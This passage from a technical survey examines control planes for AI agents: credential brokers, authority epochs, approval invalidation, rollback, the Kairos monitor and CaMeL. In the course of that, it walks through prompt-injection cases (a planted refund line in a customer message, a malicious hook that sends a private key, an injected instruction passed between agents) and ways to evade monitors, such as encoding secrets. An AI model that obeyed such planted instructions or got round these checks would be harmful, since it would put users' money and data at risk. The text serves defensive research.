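The cloud provider has to refuse changes from everyone except the broker. On AWS, organisation-wide policies can deny risky operations to any identity that is not the broker or a session it created. If AWS can't limit a credential to a particular port, the request has to go through the proxy, which checks the port before forwarding the request. He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change production under these conditions without a valid, unused and current certificate. They go through the possible failures and find that either the broker or the cloud provider would refuse the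 change in each case. The proof assumes that no agent has a leftover credential of its own. An operator can check this, but it is hard to keep true in an old system with many scripts. The proof also does not cover whether the change was a good idea or whether a prompt injection suggested it, which the admission service has to judge.

He and Yu tested 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of bad request or fault, and the broker refused them all. They also crashed the broker 50 times. In the 25 crashes before it contacted the cloud provider, no change happened. In the other 25, the broker later determined what had happened without repeating a change. He and Yu designed the attacks and simulated the network failures, so the results mainly show that the checks work as written.

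The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 to an AWS firewall change. Most of the AWS delay, 85.3 milliseconds, came from looking up the firewall's current state.

Even with that lookup, the system is not atomic, because the broker reads the state, then obtains a credential, then makes the change. On AWS, obtaining the credential takes a median of 46.7 milliseconds, and the firewall can change during that time. He and Yu acknowledge that the cloud provider may also return an outdated state. Revocation has a longer delay, because each copy of the broker refreshes its revocation data every five seconds. In the tests, the broker kept accepting revoked certificates for 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most.

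A strict comparison can also block requests over harmless changes. When He and Yu allowed no differences, the broker refused requests after any change to the target, even an edited description or label. This affected 4.2% of requests in their simulated workload. An operator can set a looser tolerance, but then has to decide in advance which differences are harmless.

For a firewall change, this is a great improvement on an agent with permanent administrator access. An attacker who takes over the agent would need a certificate for the exact change and a matching state. But an operator still can't be certain that the state the broker checked is the state in which the port opens.

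### Permissions with a version number

Comparing the whole state of a target can be slow, so another approach is to number each version of the permissions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each agent's current permissions an "authority epoch", a number that goes up whenever those permissions change. Every authorised action carries the epoch in which it was authorised, and the gate refuses any action whose epoch is out of date.

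For example, a trading agent receives authorisation for an order in epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. Markets then become more volatile than in any test of the agent. The evidence that supported its trading limit no longer applies, so the system lowers the limit and moves to epoch 42, even though nobody has edited the policy or changed the agent. The gate refuses the order because its authorisation came from epoch 41, and the agent has to apply again under the lower limit. A program that treated everything in the queue as already approved would still send the order.

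The security organisation OWASP calls a similar failure "Workflow Authorization Drift". In the case Shajari takes from OWASP, a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes through on the old authorisation.

How much an epoch protects depends on where the system compares it. Shajari distinguishes several arrangements, including these:

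| Where the comparison happens | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| When the agent makes the request | The permission was current at that time |
| Just before the call to an outside service | The gap is shorter but still open |
| At the outside service, which rejects old epochs | Protection until the service accepts the action, if it applies the check correctly |
| In the same transaction as the change | An outdated permission cannot produce the change |

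An epoch wouldn't by itself prevent the $105,000 overspend. When one agent pays, less money remains for the other, but the other agent's permissions may not change. Its epoch would change only if the operator had made the remaining budget part of those permissions.

Epochs also miss changes that affect only one action. Suppose the trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department clears one for $8,000 and then withdraws the clearance. The agent's general permissions haven't changed, so its epoch is still current. Shajari proposes a second version number for the facts behind individual authorisations, but the prototype doesn't include it.

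Shajari tested the prototype in a trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved outside the range in which the agent had proved reliable. The system cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000, withdrew live trading and advanced the epoch. In another test, the gate refused an order from an earlier epoch, and the broker received no call. As a control, Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard. The epoch stayed the same, and an action authorised before the change remained valid.

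These tests show that the comparison works inside one program. The outdated order went straight to the gate without waiting in a real queue, and no outside broker checked an epoch. Detection is also a limit, because if the market data arrives late, the old epoch and its permissions remain current.

### When the facts behind an approval change

Bhadane and colleagues start with individual approvals. In their first example, an insurance company lets a claims agent approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves $4,800, but before the payment, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. A simple check at the time of payment would catch this by comparing the new amount with the limit.

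Their example of a commercial property policy is harder. A program finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines in the application. The agent summarises them as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter without the necessary authority approves the policy. A senior underwriter then reviews all three and gives a valid approval. Before the policy takes effect, an inspector reports a fourth exception. A gate that checks only for a senior underwriter's approval will let the policy through, even though that underwriter never considered the fourth exception.

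To catch this, the controller separates approvals from allowances. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, and an allowance is the controller's permission to act now. The controller records everything the decision depended on, including the facts, the version of the rules and the reviewer's authority. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses, and it stays invalid even if the old value returns, because the controller keeps the change in its log.

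A connector outside the model holds the credentials and performs the action. Just before doing so, it checks with the controller that the allowance is still valid. The controller must not add any event to its log between this check and the connector sending the request. This prevents a newly logged event from invalidating the allowance before the request is sent, but the facts can still change before the outside service acts.

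Bhadane and colleagues prove that every governed action that is irreversible or binding on outsiders has a current permission when the connector sends it. The result follows fairly directly from four assumptions: every governed action passes through the controller, every relevant event enters the log in time, nobody alters the log or the stored rules, and no event comes between the last check and the sending. The second assumption is hard to meet. If the inspector's report is still in someone's inbox and not in the log, the controller treats the old approval as current. The same happens if the developer forgot to list inspection findings among the facts on which an approval depends.

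Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, without a live agent, to compare their controller with a version that checked each action only once. Of 23 actions that the rules forbade by the end of the case, 15 took effect under the one-time check and one under the controller. The connector had sent that one action while it was still valid, but the facts changed before it was complete. The controller also made more work for people, sending 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, compared with 5 for the one-time check.

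The comparison is weak evidence of how much better the controller is than existing products, because Bhadane and colleagues wrote the rules and the cases themselves and chose an alternative that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that a policy engine could catch many of the same changes if it checked the current facts before each action. An experiment with several cases like the fourth exception, where the current rules still appear satisfied, would show how much the record of past approvals adds.

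They also tested whether the controller cancels too many approvals. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, a version that reacted to every change in the file cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while a version that tracked only listed dependencies cancelled none. But the researchers had drawn up the lists by hand for cases they had written themselves, which is much easier than listing every fact that matters to a real underwriter.

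### A grant for one exact action

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, October 2026) puts more of the conditions into the permission itself. Its example is draining a node, which means taking a server out of active service. A signed grant specifies the agent, the action, the node and the node's version number when the agent proposed the change. An agent with a grant to drain a test node can't use that grant on a production database, because the gateway compares the request with the grant. The gateway also holds the credentials, so the agent can't contact the node directly.

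Each grant draws on an allowance that can be used only once. Before sending the request, the gateway atomically records in a shared store that the allowance has been used, so if two gateways try to use the same grant simultaneously, only one succeeds. A replacement grant draws on the same allowance, so reissuing a grant does not create a second permission.

The allowance also stays used if the target's reply gets lost. The node may or may not have drained, and the agent can't find out by trying again. Someone has to establish what happened before issuing a new permission.

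KedgeFlow distinguishes three levels of protection at the target:

- At level A, the target checks the condition and makes the change in one atomic step.
- At level B, the gateway checks the condition just before sending the request, which leaves a gap.
- At level C, the system only observes the effect after the target has accepted the request.

Only level A meets Fernandez's requirement for the condition in the grant. If someone has modified the node since the agent proposed the action, the node's version number no longer matches and the target rejects the action. Every other program that can change the node must use the same kind of check, or it could alter the node without the target detecting a conflict. The level applies to a particular action and route, so one product may offer level A for one operation and level C for another.

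He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can use each allowance, and that every request the gateway sends matches a grant, a successful claim on the allowance and a final authorisation. They assume that the shared store never loses or rolls back its records. They don't prove that the target makes the change exactly once, since a network could deliver one request twice. The target would have to recognise the duplicate, for instance with an idempotency key.

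The tests supported the claims about the gateway. He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances, and each allowance was used exactly once. When 32 calls presented the same grant at the same time, the target made only one change. The gateway also rejected forged approvals, altered parameters and grants meant for another gateway. When He and Yu wrote a deliberately permissive policy that approved a harmful drain, KedgeFlow carried out the drain exactly as approved.

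The target in these tests was a mock built to perform the level A check. All three copies of the shared store ran on one computer, and He and Yu did not test crashes or real cloud services. A company gets the full protection only if its databases and cloud providers offer a suitable check for the operations it needs.

Even with level A everywhere, KedgeFlow protects each resource separately. He and Yu describe a service with three nodes that needs at least two of them. While all three are healthy, two agents each get permission to drain a different node. Both permissions are exact, both version numbers are current and each agent uses its permission once, but the service still ends up with only one node.

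This is the same problem as the overspent budget. Draining one node doesn't change the version number of the other, so the version checks on both nodes pass. To prevent this, the system would have to count the healthy nodes in the same atomic step as the drain, or make each agent reserve part of the service's spare capacity beforehand. He and Yu leave such reservations to future work. A single decision-maker like Sterling's could refuse the second drain, provided every drain went through it and its list of healthy nodes was correct.

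## Holding, committing and undoing effects

A valid permission for one action doesn't help when a task needs several actions and a later one fails. Suppose the online shop refunds a broken kettle only if a courier can collect it. The agent marks order 8841 as refunded in the shop's database, pays the customer $120, emails a confirmation and then tries to book a courier, but none serves the address. The customer now has the money, the email and the kettle, and the shop's manager asks an engineer to roll everything back.

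### Three things called rollback

The engineer could do any of three things. The first is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's own state, from before the refund. The agent's history then contains no payment or email, but the customer still has both. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding a session can't undo outside effects, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence*. Restoring a checkpoint may also lead the agent to repeat the payment, because it has no record of the first one.

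Another kind of rollback discards an effect that a gate still holds. If the confirmation email is discarded at the gate, the shop has nothing to explain to the customer. This kind of rollback leaves no trace outside the system, but it works only before the commit point.

After the commit point, the shop can only compensate with new effects, such as charging the customer $120 or emailing a correction. The customer's bank statement will show both the refund and the charge.

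| Completed step | Class | What the shop can do when the courier booking fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as refunded | Reversible | Restore the old value in its own database |
| Pay $120 | Compensable | Charge the customer, if the customer agrees and the card still works |
| Email the confirmation | Irreversible | Send a correction, though the customer may already have read the first email |

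An action's class depends partly on the shop's arrangements. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies effects by whether a later action can undo them and whether the software can delay them. It puts money transfers in the same class as emails and holds both, which is sensible if the shop can't count on getting its money back.

The simplest improvement is to book the courier first, pay the refund second and send the email last. If the booking fails, no refund or email has gone out. But the model chooses the order of its tool calls, so an instruction to book first doesn't guarantee that order. To enforce it, the control plane has to hold the refund and the email until the booking succeeds.

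### Holding doubtful effects at the boundary

*Kairos*, published in October 2026, holds the effects it can't yet determine whether to allow. It runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine, and every change to the working files and every network request must pass through a monitor on the host computer. The monitor releases, refuses or defers each effect, and the agent keeps working while a deferred effect waits.

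In an example from Kairos's developers, an agent is setting up a code repository by following a guide on a web page. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include this step, so a monitor that blocks every hook would disrupt ordinary work, while one that allows every hook would let in malicious scripts. Kairos writes the hook to a staged copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that request, and Kairos discards the hook.

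Holding the hook lets Kairos check more of the run before deciding. A monitor that can only allow or block would have had to decide before the hook ran. Like the editing monitors of Ligatti and colleagues, Kairos can therefore enforce more than Schneider's safety properties.

More formally, let σ be the sequence of events that reach the monitor, and obs(σ) the sequence of effects that become visible outside. An effect enters obs(σ) only when the monitor releases it. Three guarantees follow, whatever the agent does and whoever makes the decisions:

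- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees depend on the isolation layer, which must give the agent no other way out, provide a staging area for file changes, and be able to hold outgoing requests. In the prototype, the staging area is a second layer over the working folder, which Kairos can later merge or discard. A firewall sends all network traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request and can hold it.

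Requests are harder to hold than files because the agent may need the reply. If it only needs to know that a request succeeded, the proxy can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. A stand-in won't work if the agent is fetching a web page, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent.

In the shop example, the agent could receive a stand-in reply that the refund had succeeded. If the agent then tried to include the contents of that reply in the confirmation email, Kairos would have to settle the refund before releasing the email. The prototype is stricter and settles any held effects before handling another request that makes an external change, so it couldn't hold both the refund and the email until a courier accepted the job.

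Kairos also can't restore the agent's state, because it treats the agent as a black box. After a refusal, the agent's history may still contain the stand-in reply that the refund succeeded. The monitor therefore sends the agent a notice that the effect did not happen and that the rest of the task still stands.

The trusted computing base consists of the host, the monitor and the isolation layer. The developers don't consider covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine. They also let traffic to the model provider through without a decision, because an agent running a commercial model needs it. They assume that the provider doesn't work with the attacker.

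### Who decides what to release

The three guarantees would hold even if the monitor released every bad effect. To decide which effects to release, *Kairos* first applies a written policy. The policy refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that determine what the effect does, such as a recipient or a command, come from a source the operator trusts, and if the operator has cleared the data for that destination. It defers everything else to an "oracle", which can't override a rule. The oracle can be a person, but in the tests it was a second language model.

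The shop could therefore forbid unapproved refunds, and no message from a customer could make the oracle release one. But the rule would have to identify an unapproved refund from a web request, without a tool's name. The policy also detects secrets by matching text, so an agent could get a password past the check by encoding it first.

The developers tested Kairos on three sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo contains 97 tasks and 629 injection cases. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent can't know all the necessary steps at the start, and 560 injection cases. In AutoDojo, an attacking model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

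| Benchmark and agent | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% | 59.8%, 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% | 55.5%, 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% | Not given |

On AgentDojo, Kairos helped the agent finish more tasks under attack, probably because an undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, while Kairos prompts the agent to continue that task. On AgentDyn, holding effects reduced utility because later steps needed the results of held ones. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

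When the developers made the monitor refuse everything the policy couldn't approve, instead of consulting the oracle, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. When a task told the agent to follow a document, the oracle sometimes mistook the document's instructions for the user's. The AutoDojo attacks that still succeeded exploited this mistake. The attacking model could see only whether each attempt worked, so an attacker who knew the oracle's design might do better.

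None of these tests used the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the developers connected the policy and the oracle through an adapter that reported each tool's name and arguments, which the real boundary would not supply. The results are good evidence about the decision procedure under favourable conditions, but they don't test the confinement. The developers ran each configuration once, with agents that are now well behind the best models.

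Measured separately, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request. The oracle increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of effects on its own, which kept token use down.

### Undoing a chain of effects

Holding works only until the commit point, and few agent designs deal with what comes after. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep state between tasks. Only 27 expose any rollback mechanism for decisions that the stored state affected, while 269 deal with retrieving state. None reports how often recovery succeeds after the state becomes corrupted, or what resources it requires. The survey is a scoping estimate, not a census, and it centres on persistent state, so it doesn't count systems that can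 reverse a payment. But several of its search rounds targeted work on rollback, so the scarcity is probably real.

A common starting point is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into steps T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub> and gives each step T<sub>i</sub> a compensating action C<sub>i</sub>. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the system runs C<sub>j−1</sub>, …, C<sub>1</sub>. When the shop's courier booking, T<sub>4</sub>, fails, the system sends a correction email, charges the customer and then removes the "refunded" mark. The compensating actions run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each step takes effect immediately, so the system doesn't have to lock the customer's order while it waits, but outsiders can see and act on the unfinished state.

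*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents. It records each operation, its dependencies and its compensating action, and separate agents check the plan. In the paper's travel example, the system cancels the hotel and the train if the flight booking fails.

The SagaLLM paper tests its design on planning problems. In one, a delayed flight disrupts a family's Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7, working alone, planned for the host to go out while the turkey was in the oven, although the instructions required someone to stay home. SagaLLM goes back to a saved state, combines the old constraints with the new ones and plans again. This is a good reason to keep constraints outside the model's conversation, but the test doesn't show whether SagaLLM could undo a real booking, which an airline might refuse to cancel.

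*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on language models for too much of the recovery. In SagaLLM, a model writes the code that carries out the plan, finds the action that undoes each tool call, and works out that action's inputs. RAC instead writes every tool call to a persistent log. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault seems temporary, and then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, ordinary code goes through the log and compensates every completed call, starting with those that depend on others.

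A language model still has a role in that last stage. A developer can declare that `cancel_flight` undoes `book_flight`, but if nobody has, RAC uses a model to find the pair. Most of the tests relied on the model for this. If RAC finds no compensating action, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this choice because a system that required a way to undo every action would flag harmless operations such as printing text. But if neither the developer nor the model finds a way to reverse a refund, RAC treats the refund as harmless too.

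Perera and colleagues compared the systems on a task in which an agent books flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary LangGraph agent in none, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model, all four approaches failed all three runs, and Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations were the cause. Three runs are very few, but the result suggests that deterministic rollback can still fail when a model supplies parts of the procedure.

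SagaLLM could also undo far too much. In a scheduling task where a machine was permanently broken and SagaLLM's effort was not limited, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so some of its faults may come from their version.

### Undo as a condition for acting

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services and refuses any action that has no undo action. Language models diagnose a fault and propose repairs. Before each change, the system saves the state of the affected resource on a stack. If a repair fails, ordinary code rather than a model takes the saved states off the stack one by one and restores them. If an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

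The system scores the severity of a state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub> · alerts + *w*<sub>2</sub> · broken service agreements + *w*<sub>3</sub> · lost capacity

with positive weights. A repair may contain up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair, and otherwise it undoes everything. In one example, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. It follows by induction that no completed repair leaves the service in a worse state than when STRATUS detected the fault.

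The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. The guarantee depends mostly on the second assumption, and Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo is hard to achieve when a change involves an application's own data or outside services. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. Chen and colleagues call the severity of 30 "hidden" because other agents don't act on it, but the service's users would notice the outage.

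Across several models, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmark suites. Exact undo is realistic for STRATUS because cloud platforms such as Kubernetes can return a resource to a recorded description. The shop would have to give up its confirmation emails to adopt the same rule, because a sent email can't be undone.

### Holding some effects and compensating others

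Atomix runs reversible actions immediately, so that the agent gets real replies, and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions until the whole group of actions is ready to commit. In the shop's case, Atomix would update the database and book the courier at once, but hold the refund and the email. When the booking failed, it would restore the database entry and discard the refund and the email, which would have made the customer a false promise.

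Recovery doesn't depend on a language model. A developer writes an adapter for each tool, which names the affected resources, gives the effect's class and supplies any compensating action. The runtime then "seals" the group, after which the agent can't add anything to it. Each sealed transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that fixes its place in line. Each resource *r* has a marker, its frontier, which the surrounding program advances to a given number only after every earlier transaction that touches *r* has finished. *T* may commit when

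frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether failed tasks still sent their emails. They ran 500 trials for each design, covering five causes of failure, including timeouts and outdated information. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails. Replaying from checkpoints sent 200, and their version of a saga sent 400 because it compensates only after sending. All the designs delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. But when the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 invalid emails, so its protection depends on developers classifying tools correctly.

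Two older designs also sent no invalid emails once the researchers had connected them to the email tool. Connecting them took 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix had no clear lead in recovering from faults either. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, it completed 17 of 30 retail tasks (57%) without leftover effects. Checkpoint replay completed 16 (53%), and the other designs completed between 0% and 7%. The researchers compared Atomix with reconstructions of these methods, not the original products.

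Atomix still can't release two irreversible effects as a single step. If the courier accepts the job and the task commits, Atomix sends the refund and the email one after the other. If the email service fails after the refund has gone through, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports exactly which effects happened. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software above the tools can remove this gap. The payment provider and the email service would have to support a joint protocol in which both promise to act before either does, and ordinary services don't offer one.

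### When nobody knows whether the effect happened

Every design so far depends on knowing which effects have happened, and this can be unclear when a reply is lost. Looking up the refund doesn't always show whether it went through, because the provider's records may show no refund while the first request is still in flight. A second request would then pay the customer twice.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes when it is safe to retry a request. A retry is safe while the provider still recognises the request's idempotency key. Otherwise, it requires evidence that the first request has not taken effect and can't do so later.

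Their controller keeps a set *B* of all the states that fit what it has observed. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, it updates the set to

*B*′ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B*, and taking *a* in state *s* would produce *o* }

where *f* gives the next state. The controller permits an action only if it would cause no new violation in any state in *B*. A small chance of paying twice therefore blocks a retry just as firmly as a large one. The controller certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and would still hold after all requests in flight had landed. If nobody knows how long a request may stay in flight, the task remains unresolved.

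Zhu and colleagues asked two small language models to recover from such failures and applied the same safety check to every action. The models reached certified completion in 30 of 58 cases with a planner's advice, and in 9 with the evidence alone. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each certified 28 of 37 cases, so the elaborate planning may not be necessary. The controller had a complete list of the ways each service could behave, which a real payment provider is unlikely to supply.

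Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it doesn't always work better than retrying blindly. *UndoBench* (2026) compared the two methods on 12 workflows with faults that occurred before the change took effect. Among trials where the agent could do the task under normal conditions, blind retries recovered 78.4% and checking first recovered 77.3%. Blind retries were safe from duplication here because the effect had not yet happened. The check matters when the effect happened but the reply was lost. When the checking method couldn't observe whether a customer's service contract had already been renewed, it left the contract unchanged.

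### Compensation needs its own permission

Charging the customer $120 to reverse the refund is a separate payment. The supervisor's approval of the refund doesn't authorise this charge, and the customer may have to agree to it. The card may be declined, or the charge may time out and leave the shop with a second unknown outcome. Zhu and colleagues therefore put compensating actions through the same check as any other action.

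A failed compensation can also prevent earlier steps from being undone. In RAC's published algorithm, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and sends the user an error report. If the charge fails, RAC never undoes the database entry, so the order stays marked as refunded. Here the mark happens to be correct, because the customer still has the money.

Strict stop controls can also block repairs. After an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses every later effect from that run, including one meant to repair the damage. The shop would have to make the repair in a new run with its own approval.

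Meanwhile, other people and agents may have acted on the original effect. The customer may have read the email and bought a new kettle, and a colleague's agent may have found the order marked as refunded and closed the complaint. Restoring the database entry doesn't undo the purchase or reopen the complaint. Atomix can make its own transactions wait for earlier ones on the same order. When agents tried to cancel an order and change its address at the same time, Atomix prevented all conflicts in 100 simulated runs, while locking each call separately let through about five conflicts per run. But outside services and their users can see a reversible effect as soon as it happens, and Atomix can't stop them from acting on it.

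### A restored agent may pay again

Khan found that LangGraph repeated steps on resume. Restoring a checkpoint can also lead to duplicate payments that a bank doesn't detect. A bank can recognise a repeated payment by its reference number, but a restored model may generate a new one. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent that had made a payment under a reference number it had generated itself. In all ten trials, the agent paid again under a new number, and the simulated bank accepted the payment. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. An attacker who can provoke a restore at the right moment could exploit this.

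Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. The checkpoint contains the single-use approval but no record of its use, so the agent may present it again for a different action. The simulated approval service accepted the reused approval in both trials when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals. Khan regards these two attacks as adversarial versions of the faults in saving and resuming runs.

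Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible effect outside the agent and, after a restore, using a small language model to compare new requests with the log. They haven't built this comparison, and they acknowledge that the model might misjudge a request or an attacker might deceive it. For the shop's refund, it would be safer to use a fixed key like those in SoundGate's tests and keep the list of used approvals in a database that restoring the agent doesn't affect.

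## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

A fixed key and an outside list of used approvals stop a restored agent from paying the same refund twice. They don't help if an attacker proposed the refund.

### A refund that passes every check

Suppose the online shop now allows refunds of up to $150 without a supervisor's approval. An employee asks the agent to handle a new message about order 8841, the broken kettle. The customer describes the fault and adds a line meant for the agent, saying that the shop has also agreed to refund $140 for order 9120. Order 9120 is a toaster that works. If the model treats that line as true, it proposes `issue_refund(order=9120, amount=140)`.

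The gate finds a real order, an amount below the limit and no earlier refund, so it releases the payment. Releasing the same call would have been correct if an employee had requested it. The tool's name and arguments don't show who requested the refund, so no rule based on them alone can distinguish the two cases. A lower limit would reduce the loss but not prevent it.

### A program written before the message arrives

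Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL. The design builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work without ever reading untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. This protects the choice of tools, but an attacker can still tamper with the data passed to a correctly chosen tool, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from.

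In the shop, the employee's request is trusted and the customer's message is not. The privileged model receives only the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, perhaps like this:

```
msg = read_message(order=8841)
claim = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Is the item broken? What refund is requested? {msg}", Claim)
if claim.broken:
    issue_refund(order=8841, amount=claim.amount)
```

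An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message and stores it in `msg` with a tag recording its source. It then passes the message to the quarantined model, which must return a `Claim` containing a yes or no and a number. The planted line may fool this model completely, but the model can't request a refund for the toaster. The program's only refund call uses the order number that came from the employee. If only the interpreter can use the payment key, the planted refund can't happen, even though no part of the system recognised the attack.

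The customer could instead write that the kettle cost $150, when it cost $120. The quarantined model returns 150, which the gate's limit allows. CaMeL can still block the refund by using tags, which record a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and decides whether to allow the call. The shop could write a policy that refuses any refund whose amount came from a customer. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar rule for payments, which forbids sending money when untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount.

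With that policy, the program above would also fail for an honest customer, because the amount always comes from the message. The privileged model would have to write a program that takes the price from the shop's order record instead. The message would then affect only whether the refund happens.

### What the message can still change

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that a run stays within a program determined only by trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. A customer can therefore still get a refund by lying about a kettle, just as they could by lying to an employee.

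The guarantee holds no matter what the quarantined model writes, but it offers less protection against the privileged model. If the privileged model misunderstands the employee and writes a program that refunds every open order, CaMeL will run it unless a policy stops it. Control-flow integrity therefore prevents interference by outsiders, but only the policies can rule out a bad action regardless of which program the model writes. The privileged model also reads tool descriptions, which CaMeL treats as trusted, so an attacker who can write one of them can give that model instructions directly.

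Someone has to write the policies, and the policies can enforce only what the tags record. When the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, the address stays tagged as untrusted. This is easy to track because the value came directly from the email. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) express the separation of instructions from data in a formal language and prove a theorem about how information can flow through it. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. For example, a program might set a case's priority to "normal" and change it to "urgent" if the customer mentions a lawyer. If the customer doesn't, the interpreter never runs the second assignment, so the priority may keep its trusted label even though it depends on the customer's message.

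### Results on AgentDojo and later models

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with "provable security" in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test Kairos. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that an undefended agent solved 84%. A seven-point loss is modest for a security guarantee, but this guarantee depends on the interpreter working as designed and on the chosen policies, and CaMeL's developers argued for it without a formal proof.

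Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a multi-agent version of CaMeL on later models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Each model faced 949 injection cases per setup. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded against any model. GPT-5.5's result without CaMeL covers only the attacks in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods during the contest succeeded against every frontier model included.

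All these tests ran with no policies switched on, because any selection would have been arbitrary. The result is good evidence for separating program from data, but it provides little evidence about attacks that change only a value, such as the inflated kettle price.

CaMeL lowered agents' success rates more on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks than on the original AgentDojo. The drop was 21.6 percentage points on average, and 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model commits to a program before it has any results. This is also what protects the agent, but it means the model can't add a step when a result reveals that one is needed. The model also has to know the format of every tool's reply in advance. CaMeL was much slower than lighter defences in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), since each task may require generating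 a program, regenerating it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when several protected agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent fetched the records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into a sentence beginning "Send this summary to Julie" and passed it to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model received the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that also sent the email.

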